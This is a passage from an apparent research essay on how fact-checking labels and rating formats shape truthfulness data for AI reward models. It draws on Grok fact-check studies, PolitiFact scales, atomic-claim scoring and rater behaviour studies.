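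Volunteers still wrote 2,981 confirming notes on the posts in the sample, or 27.3% of all notes there. Raters marked these notes helpful in 60.6% of ratings, compared with 50.0% for notes that flagged a post as misleading. Across the whole system, however, confirming notes have scored slightly lower than the others since 2023.

A developer who trained a model on the displayed notes would therefore have no examples of a confirmed claim. The developer also could not treat every displayed note as a "false" label. Of the 171 notes displayed on posts that Grok had labelled true, 37.4% objected to the post's framing, added context or corrected a detail without disputing its main claim. Volunteers are also more likely to write notes on popular posts. They wrote notes on 34.4% of the most-liked fifth of the sample and 1.2% of the least-liked fifth, although Grok labelled about half the posts in each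 group true.

### Limits of Grok's verdicts as a measure

The 51.4% figure counts Grok's verdicts, which are sometimes wrong. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) compared Grok's ratings of 100 posts with those of professional fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while they agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. A later version of the study, which Wack and Warren cite, covered 188 posts and found a smaller gap (57.9% versus 59.3%).

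In one of Wack and Warren's two checks, two people read 100 of Grok's answers to test how well another AI model had sorted them into true, false, mixed and declined. This didn't measure whether the answers were right. In the other check, Perplexity, a rival AI system with web search, judged the posts behind 600 requests. Where Perplexity reached a clear verdict, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Adjusting for the disagreements puts the share of true claims at 50.2%, counted by request rather than by post. This is only partly reassuring, since two AI systems that search the same web may make the same errors.

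The direction of Grok's errors matters more than their number. If Grok accepts 90% of true posts and 30% of false ones, a result of 51.4% would mean that about 36% of the posts were true. If it accepts 70% of true posts and 10% of false ones, the true share would be about 69%. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but it is clearly higher than in professional fact-checks. For it to be as low as 8%, Grok would have to accept nearly half of all false posts, even if it accepted 90% of the true ones.

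The sample also has selection effects. Renault and colleagues report that people who ask Grok for fact-checks lean Republican, and that users of both parties more often query posts by Republicans. About 12% of the posts had disappeared by the time the researchers collected them, and their authors may have deleted some because they were false. Some requests were not sincere, but excluding those that looked rhetorical raised the true share only to 53.2%. Every post had attracted at least one doubter, so the sample does not show what share of all posts on X is true.

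### Why the share of false claims matters

The mix of true and false claims changes how far one can trust a rater, even when the rater's skill stays the same. Take a rater who catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If f is the share of claims that are false, then:

share of flags that are right = 0.80f / (0.80f + 0.10(1 − f))

The table applies this to 1,000 claims with three different mixes.

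| | 75% false | 50% false | 4% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 600 | 400 | 32 |
| True claims flagged | 25 | 50 | 96 |
| Share of flags that are right | 96% | 89% | 25% |
| Share of accepted claims that are true | 60% | 82% | 99% |

The left-hand column resembles published fact-checks. In the international database described earlier, fact-checkers rated 76% of claims false. The right-hand column is closer to what an AI system writes on a familiar subject. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for texts of 100 to 500 words and checked each fact separately. The share of facts that lacked support was 2% to 3% in descriptions of things and concepts, and 5% to 10% in biographies.

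A developer who tested this rater on old fact-checks would conclude that the flags were almost always right. But on AI answers in which 4% of claims were false, three in four flags would be wrong. The developer would not see this problem in the overall accuracy, which would rise from 82.5% to 89.6%. A rater who never flagged anything would score 96% on the same answers. If the developer then penalised the model for every flagged claim, most of the penalties would fall on true statements. The penalties would do the most harm if the rater's mistakes followed a pattern that a reward model could learn, such as flagging surprising truths more often than unsurprising ones.

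The example assumes that the rater works equally well on every mix of true and false claims. Real raters may not, since someone who has seen 50 true claims in a row could easily stop checking carefully.

### Which prompts enter preference data

Preference data involves selection, though it does not usually start from doubtful claims. Developers choose which prompts to sample and which answers to pair, and raters choose which sentences to check.

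Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) observed in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* that developers often trained reward models on a handful of public datasets, so the choice of prompts in one dataset may have affected many models. The AI company Anthropic let crowdworkers raise any topic they liked for its early models, but *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies train their models, found no information on how Anthropic chose prompts in later work.

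The public datasets differ in content. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analyses 41,787 examples from three datasets, keeping only those in which the user makes a claim. The claims in Anthropic's early dataset, HH-RLHF, are mostly about factual matters, while those in Community Alignment are relatively more often about morals, relationships and how users see themselves. The share of users' claims that are valid also differs considerably between HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, a dataset of conversations with competing models. This matters because a false claim in a prompt tests whether the model will correct the user, which a neutral question cannot do.

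Instructions can also steer raters away from facts. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) told raters to choose a topic from Wikipedia and ask non-factual questions about it. Even a random sample of real use might contain few direct questions about truth. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) classified 169,137 requests to Grok and found that users asked it to verify something in 17.8% of them.

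This evidence shows that prompts vary, but not whether the variation affects how truthful models are. A direct test would be to train copies of the same model on differently sampled prompts and compare how many false claims each makes. No such test appears to be public.

### Which answers developers pair

A comparison can teach a reward model to prefer truth only if one answer is more accurate than the other. Suppose that 90% of a model's answers are entirely correct and that errors occur independently. Two answers to the same prompt will then differ in correctness only 18% of the time. If 96% are correct, the figure falls below 8%. When both answers are correct, the rater has to choose on grounds such as style or detail.

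Developers obtain pairs of answers in several ways. *DCRM* (2025) distinguishes between pairs from one model and pairs whose answers come from different models or people. In some datasets, the stronger model's answer automatically counts as better without anyone comparing the two, which will sometimes reward a false answer. The gap in quality between paired answers also varies. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) scored several datasets with a separate reward model and found that the two answers in most HelpSteer pairs, from NVIDIA, had similar scores, while datasets such as UltraFeedback had more pairs with a clear winner.

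Some research has examined how these choices affect training. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), researchers picked seven answers to each prompt, from the lowest-scoring to the highest, and trained 21 models, one for each possible pairing. The number of comparisons also matters for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a small artificial example with three answers worth 1, 2 and 0 points. After DPO, the model chose the best answer only 21% of the time in one run, but 48% of the time with ten comparisons of every pair.

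However, these experiments measure quality by reward scores or assigned points. They show that pairing affects what a model learns, but evidence about its effect on truth is missing.

### Which sentences raters read

The evidence is better for the third kind of selection, because researchers have recorded what raters look at. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text so that raters had to move the mouse over words to read them. Three raters judged each of 1,000 pairs of answers averaging about 136 words. Raters rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but increasingly skipped them towards the end. They skipped about 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose.

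Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used webcams to track where 59 people looked. On average, people paid most attention to the early part of an answer, especially a long one, though individuals differed widely and some barely read the answer at all. In an eye-tracking study with 24 participants, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (*OASST-ETC Dataset*, 2025) also found that people read preferred and non-preferred answers differently.

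Skipping the end matters more because errors seem to be more common there. In GPT-4o's biographies, Zhao and colleagues found support for 97% of the facts in the first sentence, compared with 91% of those in later sentences. They attribute the drop to the model giving its most reliable information first and then running out of it. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that errors cluster towards the end of long summaries. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), accuracy fell by about 5% with each additional fact requested.

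These results suggest that raters read least carefully where errors are more common. But de Langis and colleagues did not test whether the skipped text contained errors. In the biographies, most of the drop in support came immediately after the first sentence. Support was already down to 92% in the second sentence, which most raters probably read. There is also much less evidence on which sentences raters fact-check than on where in the text they look.

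Agreement statistics would not reveal the problem, because raters who agreed with each other had read 58% of the words, and raters who disagreed had read 57%.

### Truthfulness data and political lean

The choice of statements may affect how reward models score subjects that the data barely mentions. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: claims based on Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to draw out false answers, and 4,000 simple statements written by AI models. They trained three sizes of Pythia, an open language model, on each dataset, then had the 12 resulting types of reward model score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement.

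In 11 of the 12 cases, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually showed a bigger gap. The leftward lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty. The models are small by today's standards and the result is now mainly of historical interest, but its cause is still unclear.

The political lean remained after Fulay and colleagues removed the political content they found in the training data, which was about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. They also tested whether style caused the lean, as it could if false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words like "not". A simple model given only runs of up to three words showed a similar lean on the AI-written statements, but not on the other three datasets. Style may therefore explain part of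 the result, and such a simple model would miss subtler differences in tone.

The lean could also have come from the underlying language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work to a follow-up. It compares reward models built on two families of language model, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. The researchers reproduced similar differences in their own controlled training runs. They did not measure political lean, but Fulay and colleagues could not rule out the same effect because they built all their truth-trained models on Pythia. Training on the same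 statements with the true and false labels swapped would help separate the two explanations. If the lean stayed the same, Pythia would be the likely source.

The choice of statements in the training data or the test could also explain the lean. Textbooks and encyclopaedias contain only some true statements, and a different selection of them might have produced a different lean. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, generated the test pairs, which were not always well matched. In one pair on clean energy, the left-leaning statement is about jobs and a sustainable future, while the right-leaning one is about subsidies distorting the market and wasting money. A reward model that gave optimistic sentences higher scores would favour the left-leaning one. Some left-leaning statements, such as those on climate, may also fit the scientific evidence better, but this cannot explain scores on pairs that express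 only values. The experiment is good evidence that training on truth labels can shift scores on other statements, but it is poor evidence that truth itself has a political lean.

### Better sampling and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to draw claims at random from a model's answers, whether or not anyone doubts them. This produces a representative mix of true and false claims, but most of the work goes into confirming true ones. At the pace reported in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, three people spend a combined total of about nine minutes on each claim. If 4% of claims are false, a developer needs to check about 2,500 claims to find 100 false ones, which takes 375 hours, compared with 20 hours if 75% are false.

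Sampling suspicious claims more heavily, then correcting for this afterwards, reduces the labelling needed. Wack and Warren did something similar when they drew equal numbers of Grok's true, false and mixed verdicts for Perplexity to check. Suppose an AI checker marks 500 of 10,000 claims as suspicious, and people label 250 of those and 250 of the other 9,500. Each labelled claim in the suspicious group then represents 2 claims, and each in the second group represents 38. If the raters find 150 false claims in the first group and 5 in the second, the estimated total is 300 + 190 = 490, or 4.9%. The labelling takes 75 hours. However, finding one more false claim in the second group would raise the estimate by 38, so the result is less certain than one might expect from 500 labels.

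For comparisons, developers could pair an accurate answer with an inaccurate one of similar length and tone. Every label would then carry information about truth, but someone would first have to check both answers, which can take an hour, whereas de Langis and colleagues paid raters $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons. A dataset of these matched pairs would also contain far more errors than normal answers do, so developers would still need a random sample to learn how the raters perform in ordinary use.

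De Langis and colleagues suggest asking raters comprehension questions about the later part of each answer, so that they read to the end. A stricter method is to assign each rater randomly chosen claims to check. GPT-4o's biographies contained about 60 facts after the first sentence, so checking them all would take one person three hours. Checking six at random would take 18 minutes and, over many answers, give a fair estimate of the error rate. But it would be a weak test of any single answer. If six of the 60 facts were false, the rater would find at least one of them only 48% of the time.

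## How rating scales change a truth verdict

After researching a claim, a rater has to record the result in the organisation's format. Some formats allow only "true" or "false", while others allow six grades, a number or a paragraph of text. A reward model receives only the recorded label, so it cannot learn a distinction that the format leaves out.

| Format | What it records | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
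| True or false | Which side of a line the claim falls on | Degree, doubt and the reason for the verdict |
| PolitiFact's six levels | Rough degree of accuracy | Whether a middle grade reflects an error or an omission |
| One to four Pinocchios | How serious the distortion is | Whether the speaker got a fact wrong or left one out |
| A number from 0 to 100 | Fine differences in the rater's judgment | What any particular number means |
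| Written verdict, no grade | The error, the evidence and any doubt | A value that a program can compare across claims |
| Several separate ratings | Correctness apart from, say, completeness | How much each rating should count |
| Choice between two answers | Which answer the rater prefers | Whether either answer is true |

The Reynolds Journalism Institute's *World of trade-offs* reports that 70% of fact-checking outlets used some kind of rating scale when the Duke Reporters' Lab counted 188 outlets worldwide.

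### Accuracy, omission and ridicule on one scale

PolitiFact's six ratings depend on more than accuracy. *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013) defines a "True" statement as accurate with nothing significant missing, and a "Mostly True" one as accurate but in need of clarification. A "Half True" statement is partly accurate but omits important details or takes things out of context. A "Mostly False" statement contains an element of truth but ignores critical facts. A "False" statement is inaccurate, and a "Pants on Fire" statement is both inaccurate and ridiculous.

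The top two levels therefore differ only in how much an accurate statement leaves out, and the bottom two only in how absurd an inaccurate statement is. Markowitz and colleagues point out that absurdity does not make a statement any more false. When they recoded "Pants on Fire" as "False", the correlation with the Washington Post's ratings hardly changed.

This matters if a developer turns the six levels into scores from 0 to 5. A language model trained on those scores would gain a point for replacing a ridiculous falsehood with a plausible one, the same reward it would get for adding a missing detail to a mostly true answer.

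Editors also consider whether a statement misleads. Jon Greenberg, a PolitiFact reporter, told the Reynolds Journalism Institute about a claim Donald Trump made on polling numbers. The Washington team leaned towards "Mostly False", but an editor in Florida argued that the number, though wrong, was not "ludicrously wrong" and did not mislead readers. PolitiFact published "Mostly True", even though its definition of that rating requires the statement to be accurate. The decision is defensible as a service to readers, but a rater asked only whether the number was right would have to say no.

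Pinocchios have a similar problem, because a politician can receive one or two without saying anything false. Ballotpedia's *The Washington Post Fact Checker* reproduces Glenn Kessler's guide, in which one Pinocchio covers selective or exaggerated statements with "no outright falsehoods", a rating readers could view as "mostly true". Two Pinocchios indicate significant omissions or exaggerations. Clear factual errors are not part of the definition until three.

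Severity also depends on what the fact-checker expects of the speaker. Kessler told the Reynolds Journalism Institute that the column once nearly gave Trump a single Pinocchio, until he realised he would have judged Barack Obama more harshly for the same words. Fact-checkers can also make this kind of mistake when judging whether a statement is true, but it is easier to make when judging how bad the statement is.

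Kessler has called the Pinocchios "a marketing gimmick", and the Columbia Journalism Review described them as "context-free and misleadingly specific". FactCheck.org gives no ratings, and Daniel Dale of CNN prefers a summary written for each claim. Such a summary can state exactly what is wrong, but Poynter notes that having to assign a rating forces a reporter to reach a conclusion.

A developer who wants to train on written verdicts must still convert them into labels. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, note that some automated fact-checking systems keep the fact-checkers' own labels, while others merge "true" with "mostly true", or "mixed evidence" with "unproven". Merging the last two can hide a difference in what the fact-checker found, because "mixed evidence" suggests evidence on both sides, whereas "unproven" may mean that there was hardly any.

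### The same statements on 3, 6 and 101 levels

If the levels are the problem, adding or removing some might help. *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (Roitero, Soprano and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 120 PolitiFact-rated statements by American politicians and 60 statements by Australian politicians, which the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) had rated on three levels. It used equal numbers of statements from each level and party.

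About 600 Americans took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker used one of three scales: three levels, six levels, or a slider from 0 to 100. They searched the web with a tool that hid the original fact-checks, and had to give the URL of a page supporting each verdict. Ten workers judged each statement on each scale, making 5,400 judgments in total.

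Agreement among workers was poor on every scale, with alphas between 0.066 and 0.131. Average ratings of the same statements on different scales correlated at only about 0.55 to 0.6 for the American statements and 0.35 to 0.5 for the Australian ones. Because different people used each scale, these correlations reflect differences among workers as well as scales.

Agreement with the experts was also similar on all three scales. Workers' average ratings tended to rise with the experts' ratings, but the differences between neighbouring PolitiFact levels were never statistically significant. Workers gave "False" and "Pants on Fire" statements much the same ratings. On the six-level scale, the researchers had replaced "Pants on Fire" with "Lie" for clarity, but "Lie" also implies that the speaker meant to deceive, which a web search can seldom establish.

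The results improved when Roitero and colleagues merged PolitiFact's six levels into two groups, one for "Half True" and above and one for everything below. The workers' average ratings for the two groups differed clearly on all three scales. Part of the improvement is statistical, because each group now contained 60 statements instead of 20. The result shows that the average of ten workers' ratings carries information about truth, but not that a single worker's label is trustworthy.

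On the finest scale, 22% of workers failed the quality checks, compared with 12% on the three-level scale and 14% on the six-level scale. About 35% of the scores on the finest scale were multiples of ten, and 23% were exactly 0, 50 or 100. Many workers were therefore using the slider as a much coarser scale. A reward model trained on such scores would learn from the difference between 62 and 67, even though that difference may be mostly noise.

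Turning levels into numbers also assumes that the steps between them are equal. Roitero and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is not strictly justified for labels such as "Half True", but averages still matched the experts' ratings better than medians or the most common rating did. The most common rating tended to make false statements look truer than the experts had judged them.

Fewer levels are therefore a sensible default for raters like these, but even a two-level scale needs a rule for where to put the cutoff. NewsBench shows that experts also disagree over thresholds. A cutoff in the middle of the scale also gives a half-truth and a fully accurate statement the same label.

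### Seven ratings instead of one

Another option is to rate different aspects of truthfulness separately. Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021), in *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, gave the same 180 statements to 200 workers, who rated each from −2 to +2 for overall truthfulness and on seven other dimensions: correctness, neutrality, comprehensibility, precision, completeness, the speaker's trustworthiness, and informativeness. A worker could record that a statement was correct but incomplete without deciding whether that made it half true or mostly true.

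The extra ratings did not help much. Alpha for the dimensions ranged from 0.02 to 0.08, barely above chance. A combined score that gave more weight to the more informative dimensions matched the experts no better than the overall rating alone.

Soprano and colleagues still argue that the dimensions capture different things, partly because workers gave identical ratings on all of them only 12% of the time. This is weak evidence, since careless clicking also produces varied ratings. The seven dimensions also had no expert ratings, so we can't tell whether, for example, the workers' completeness scores measured completeness. For the American statements, average correctness correlated at 0.86 with average overall truthfulness, which suggests that at least these two were nearly the same judgment.

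Workers also spent little time on the extra ratings. They took 85 seconds on average to rate overall truthfulness, including the search for evidence, but reportedly only 3 to 9 seconds to rate each of the seven dimensions. These times rise by about a second from each dimension to the next, in the order listed, so they may be running totals, in which case workers spent only about a second on each.

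A computer program given the workers' ratings, identities and search text predicted PolitiFact's exact level 56% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. But the search text was its most important input, so the program could have recognised statements from the search terms unless the researchers kept all ten judgments of each statement together when they divided the data for training and testing. Using all the dimensions instead of overall truthfulness alone made a small difference that was not statistically significant.

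Using all seven dimensions adds to the cost of labelling, since an AI answer with 20 claims would need 140 ratings. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) also examines whether all seven are necessary. Separate ratings are still a sound idea, but they are useful only if the rater assesses each dimension separately.

### One rating for several claims

Any scale is harder to interpret when a statement contains more than one claim. According to Adair, PolitiFact's policy is to examine the parts of a compound statement and then rate its overall accuracy. This policy accounts for Nieminen and Sankari's finding that 279 of 846 fact-checks (33%) gave one rating to several claims. The 846 leave out 12 checks, from the full sample of 858, of whether politicians had changed their positions.

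PolitiFact, for example, rated a statement by Senator Amy Klobuchar "Mostly True". She said that millions of Americans needed mental healthcare, that Iowa had only 64 public beds for it, and that numbers were similar across the country. Nieminen and Sankari thought the first claim was wholly true, since an estimated 11.2 million adults had a serious mental illness in 2017. Iowa had 64 beds or more, depending on how one counted. The comparison with other states looked wrong, because Iowa had 2 beds per 100,000 people and the country as a whole had 11.7. A reader who saw only the rating could easily think all three claims were mostly true.

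Nieminen and Sankari knew of no research on whether readers make this mistake, and PolitiFact's articles explain each part. But a reward model trained on the ratings alone would not have those explanations to correct the impression.

Ninety-two fact-checks, or 11%, rated uncheckable claims. One was Mitt Romney's prediction that Pakistan would soon have more nuclear warheads than Britain, which PolitiFact rated "Mostly True" because experts found it plausible. Here the label described how likely a forecast was, although elsewhere it means that a statement is accurate but needs clarification. PolitiFact also rated Trump's claim to have been tougher on Russia than Obama, for which there is no agreed measure.

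The 11% figure is less certain than the 33%. When both researchers independently coded a fifth of the sample, their agreement (alpha) was 0.92 for compound statements but 0.70 for uncheckable ones. They accept that some cases are borderline and that PolitiFact's discussion of them is often useful. They suggest a separate category for uncheckable claims, which would remove the pressure to call them true or false. When the Reynolds Journalism Institute asked about a rating for claims that cannot be proven, Greenberg replied that changing the scale would be "a big deal", a difficulty that developers starting a new dataset do not have.

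### Splitting answers into atomic claims

AI answers often contain far more claims than a politician's statement, so a single truth rating hides more detail. The usual solution is to split the answer into atomic claims and label each one. Min, Krishna and colleagues popularized this approach with *FActScore* (2023). They split AI-written biographies into short factual statements, checked each against Wikipedia, and reported the share that it supported, which was 58% for ChatGPT. That figure is now out of date, but developers still use the method.

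Later versions changed which claims count and how to score them. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, leaving out opinions and advice. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Yang and colleagues rewrote each claim to make sense on its own, checked it with web searches, and added credit for including enough facts. Both depend on automated claim checking, which makes errors.

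Splitting an answer into atomic claims solves the Klobuchar problem, but it loses any meaning that depends on how the claims fit together. Suppose an answer says that a mayor doubled the police budget and that crime fell the following year. Both claims may be true, but most readers will infer that the budget caused the fall, and neither claim says that. Similarly, in an example from Nieminen and Sankari, a speaker compares politicians' average salary with teachers'. Both figures could be accurate and still not be comparable, so Nieminen and Sankari recommend rating the comparison as a separate claim.

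A paragraph can also mislead by combining accurate facts about two people with the same name, as Chiang and Lee showed in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024). Each fact passes when checked alone, but the person described does not exist.

Weighting every claim equally can also give a wrong answer a high score. In the earlier river example, the answer naming the Seine got the user's only question wrong but added four accurate details about the river, so it would score 80%. Splitting an answer into claims can also remove the "probably" from "probably the Loire", so that a cautious answer and a confident one produce the same claim.

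Finally, there is no fixed size for an atomic claim. An answer with 18 true claims and 2 false ones scores 90%. If a different program splits each true claim in two but leaves the false ones whole, the same text has 36 true claims out of 38 and scores about 95%.

### Two answers under four scoring rules

Even when every claim has the correct label, a developer has to combine the labels into one score for the answer. Suppose answer A makes 20 claims, of which 2 are false, and answer B makes 6 claims, all true. The table uses four rules to compare A, B and a reply of "I don't know", which makes no claims about the subject.

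| Scoring rule | Answer A | Answer B | "I don't know" | A or B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are true | 90% | 100% | Undefined (0 out of 0) | B |
| Number of true claims | 18 | 6 | 0 | A |
| Any error fails | Fail | Pass | Pass | B |
| Overall preference | Depends on the rater | Depends on the rater | Usually loses to a plausible answer | Either |

Rewarding the share of claims that are true encourages a model to make only the claims it is most confident in, even if it omits most of what the user needs. Rewarding the number of true claims encourages padding, because false claims aren't penalized. Failing any answer that contains an error gives A, which has 18 correct claims, the same score as an answer with 20 false ones, and so also favours short answers.

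The outcome of an overall preference depends on how much checking the rater does. Suppose raters prefer A for its detail unless they find an error, in which case they choose B. A rater who checks two of A's claims at random will miss both errors 81% of the time:

(18/20) × (17/19) = 0.81

A reward model fitted to many such choices would score A about 1.4 points above B. If raters checked six claims instead, they would miss both errors 48% of the time, so the two answers would score almost the same. If they checked all 20, B would always win. The reward shifts from favouring A to favouring B as raters check more claims, even though the answers and the raters' priorities stay the same.

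Wei and colleagues try to balance accuracy against coverage. Their measure uses precision, which is the share of claims that are true, and recall, which is the number of true claims divided by a target K, up to a maximum of 1:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a target of 20 claims, A scores 0.90 and B only 0.46, because B supplies too few claims. With a target of 6, A scores 0.95 and B scores 1. Which one scores higher therefore depends on how much detail the developer thinks the question deserves. A user who wants one date needs a different target from one who wants a biography.

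### How each rule treats "I don't know"

"I don't know" is often the most truthful response a model can give, but none of the four rules handles it well. It contains no claims, so a developer who scores by the share of true claims has to decide how to score 0 out of 0. Scoring it 100% would make "I don't know" as good as B, and a model could get full marks by never answering. Scoring it 0% would make it as bad as an entirely false answer. FActScore leaves such responses out of the average, which is reasonable for describing the answers a model does give, but a model can then raise its average by declining every hard question.

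When the score is the number of true claims, "I don't know" gets 0, and a guess can't score lower. "I don't know" always passes the any-error rule, so guessing can only add a risk of failing. In a preference comparison, "I don't know" will tend to lose to any answer that looks plausible, so training on such comparisons encourages a model to guess.

One way to make the trade-off explicit is to subtract a penalty k for each false claim:

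score = true claims − k × false claims

A then scores 18 − 2k, B scores 6, and "I don't know" scores 0. A beats B if the penalty k is below 6, and "I don't know" beats A if k is above 9. The penalty also determines how sure a model should be before it makes a claim. Making a claim that has probability p of being true raises the expected score only when p is greater than k/(k + 1), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

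A developer could reasonably penalize false claims heavily in medical advice and lightly in film recommendations. This is possible only if the dataset records how many claims were true and how many were false. Someone who has only a percentage, a pass mark or a preference cannot work out those numbers.

The penalty still does not show whether the model should have known the answer. "I don't know" is a good reply to a question that nobody can answer but a poor one to a question about the capital of France. Raters should therefore research the question, even though the model made no claim, and record whether they found a reliable answer.

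### Separating truth from quality in the label

If raters prefer A to B 80% of the time, they may have believed all of A's claims, or they may have noticed its errors but valued its detail more. A reward model can't distinguish these explanations because both produce the same label. Training it to learn truth separately requires a truth label for each claim as well as a preference label for the whole answer.

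The truth label should cover only accuracy, with separate fields for ridicule, intent and severity. Each claim should make sense on its own and keep any hedge, such as "probably", from the original. Raters need one option for insufficient evidence and another for claims that nobody could check, such as predictions. They should also record the source they relied on.

Two more fields would restore some of the information lost by splitting an answer into claims. One would rate how important each claim is to the user's question, so that naming the wrong river counts for more than giving that river's correct length. The other would record whether the whole answer leaves a false impression, even if every claim in it is true. Both require judgment, and raters will probably agree on them less often than on simple facts, which is a good reason to keep them separate from the truth label.

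The data must also contain answers whose truth and quality differ, such as accurate answers that are badly written and false ones that are clear and detailed. If the better-written answer is always the true one, a reward model can predict every truth label from the writing. Having different people label truth and quality may help, because correctness ratings closely followed overall truthfulness ratings in the experiment by Soprano and colleagues.

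Finally, the format has to distinguish claims that passed a check from claims that nobody checked. If a rater looks up six of A's claims and finds no errors, the format should record six true claims and 14 unchecked ones. Recording all 20 as true would label A's two false claims as true in the training data.

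## What raters reward when they do not check the facts

Raters who have not checked an answer have to judge it by how plausible it seems. An answer seems more plausible if it fits what the rater already believes, sounds confident, reads smoothly, goes into detail or lists sources. People use these cues because they often go with truth, but a false answer can have all of them.

### Belief as the default

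The communication scholar Timothy Levine developed truth-default theory to explain why people are bad at spotting lies. It holds that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious. Suspicion might come from an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts itself, a conflict with something the listener knows, or a warning from a third person. Levine considers the default sensible because most of what people say is honest.

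A rater reading an AI answer gets few of these prompts. A chatbot doesn't act nervous or have an obvious motive, and a fluent answer seldom contradicts itself, so the rater has to rely on what they already know. In the river example, a rater who remembers that the Loire is longer than the Seine will reject the wrong answer, but one who knows only that the Seine is a big French river has no reason to doubt it. Raters who rely on prior belief are also more likely to reject true answers that surprise them.

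Levine's theory is about lies, and an AI answer can be false without anyone lying, so the theory applies to raters only by analogy. Some evidence still fits it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted each answer. They inspected a link in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had at least one, or about 10%, and tended to trust those 193 less than the others. Suspicion may have led them to check, as the theory predicts, but some may have lost trust after seeing a poor link.

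### Confident answers and missed errors

The best-known evidence on tone comes from Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They first examined how much factual errors affect an overall score. They used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusal to answer. A separate group, who did not see the list of errors, scored overall quality from 1 to 5 using whatever criteria they thought important.

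A regression then predicted the scores from the errors. Refusing to answer lowered scores the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the user's own text lowered them much less. Raters may have cared little about facts, or they may not have noticed the errors.

The second experiment suggests that they often did not notice. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively, or in simple or complex language, and collected 1,500 new texts. Crowdworkers again marked the errors. The three authors labelled 300 of the texts themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table leaves out refusals.

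| Style of answer | Factual error rate, crowdworkers | Factual error rate, authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' rate was more than half the authors' rate for cautious answers, but less than a tenth of it for assertive ones. The crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 per pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour. This implies that they typically spent less than three minutes looking for seven types of error in two texts, which is too little time to check much.

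The authors' labels are the weak point, because the authors knew what they expected to find. They call the labels a useful estimate rather than a strictly unbiased one. The 300 texts cover five styles, with about 60 texts per style, so the 12.5% and 24.6% amount to roughly 6 and 14 texts with errors. Comparing rates also doesn't show whether the crowdworkers flagged the right texts. The exact size of the gap is therefore uncertain, but its direction is more convincing, because the crowdworkers found fewer errors as the answers became more assertive while the authors found more.

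Complex language had no significant effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported, so the problem was the confident tone. A bad overall impression of an answer also affected how they judged its facts. When the researchers slipped in an answer to a different prompt, crowdworkers marked it as less factual, even though being off topic doesn't make a statement less true.

The models in that experiment are long out of date, but tone is still a poor guide to truth. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models used a hedge, such as "probably", in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. A rater who accepted every unhedged answer and rejected every hedged one would therefore accept 75.3% of the wrong answers and reject one in nine of the correct ones.

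People also respond to tone. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges only to the turns where an AI system was wrong. People then accepted 34% of the wrong turns instead of 59%, with no significant change for the correct ones. This required the researchers to know which turns were wrong. When they placed the hedges according to the system's own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedges fell on correct turns, and people became no better at telling correct turns from wrong ones. The experiment included only 36 wrong turns, so the percentages are rough, but it supports the older finding that people are less wary of an answer that sounds sure.

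### Length and detail

Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers preferred longer answers until the answers became repetitive. Newer data show the same preference among the general public, though it is weaker for questions of fact. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who asked a question and compared answers from two anonymous models that could search the web. They added features of the answers to a Bradley-Terry model to see which predicted the votes. The coefficient for length was 0.334, where 0 would mean length made no difference. For simple factual look-ups it was 0.156.

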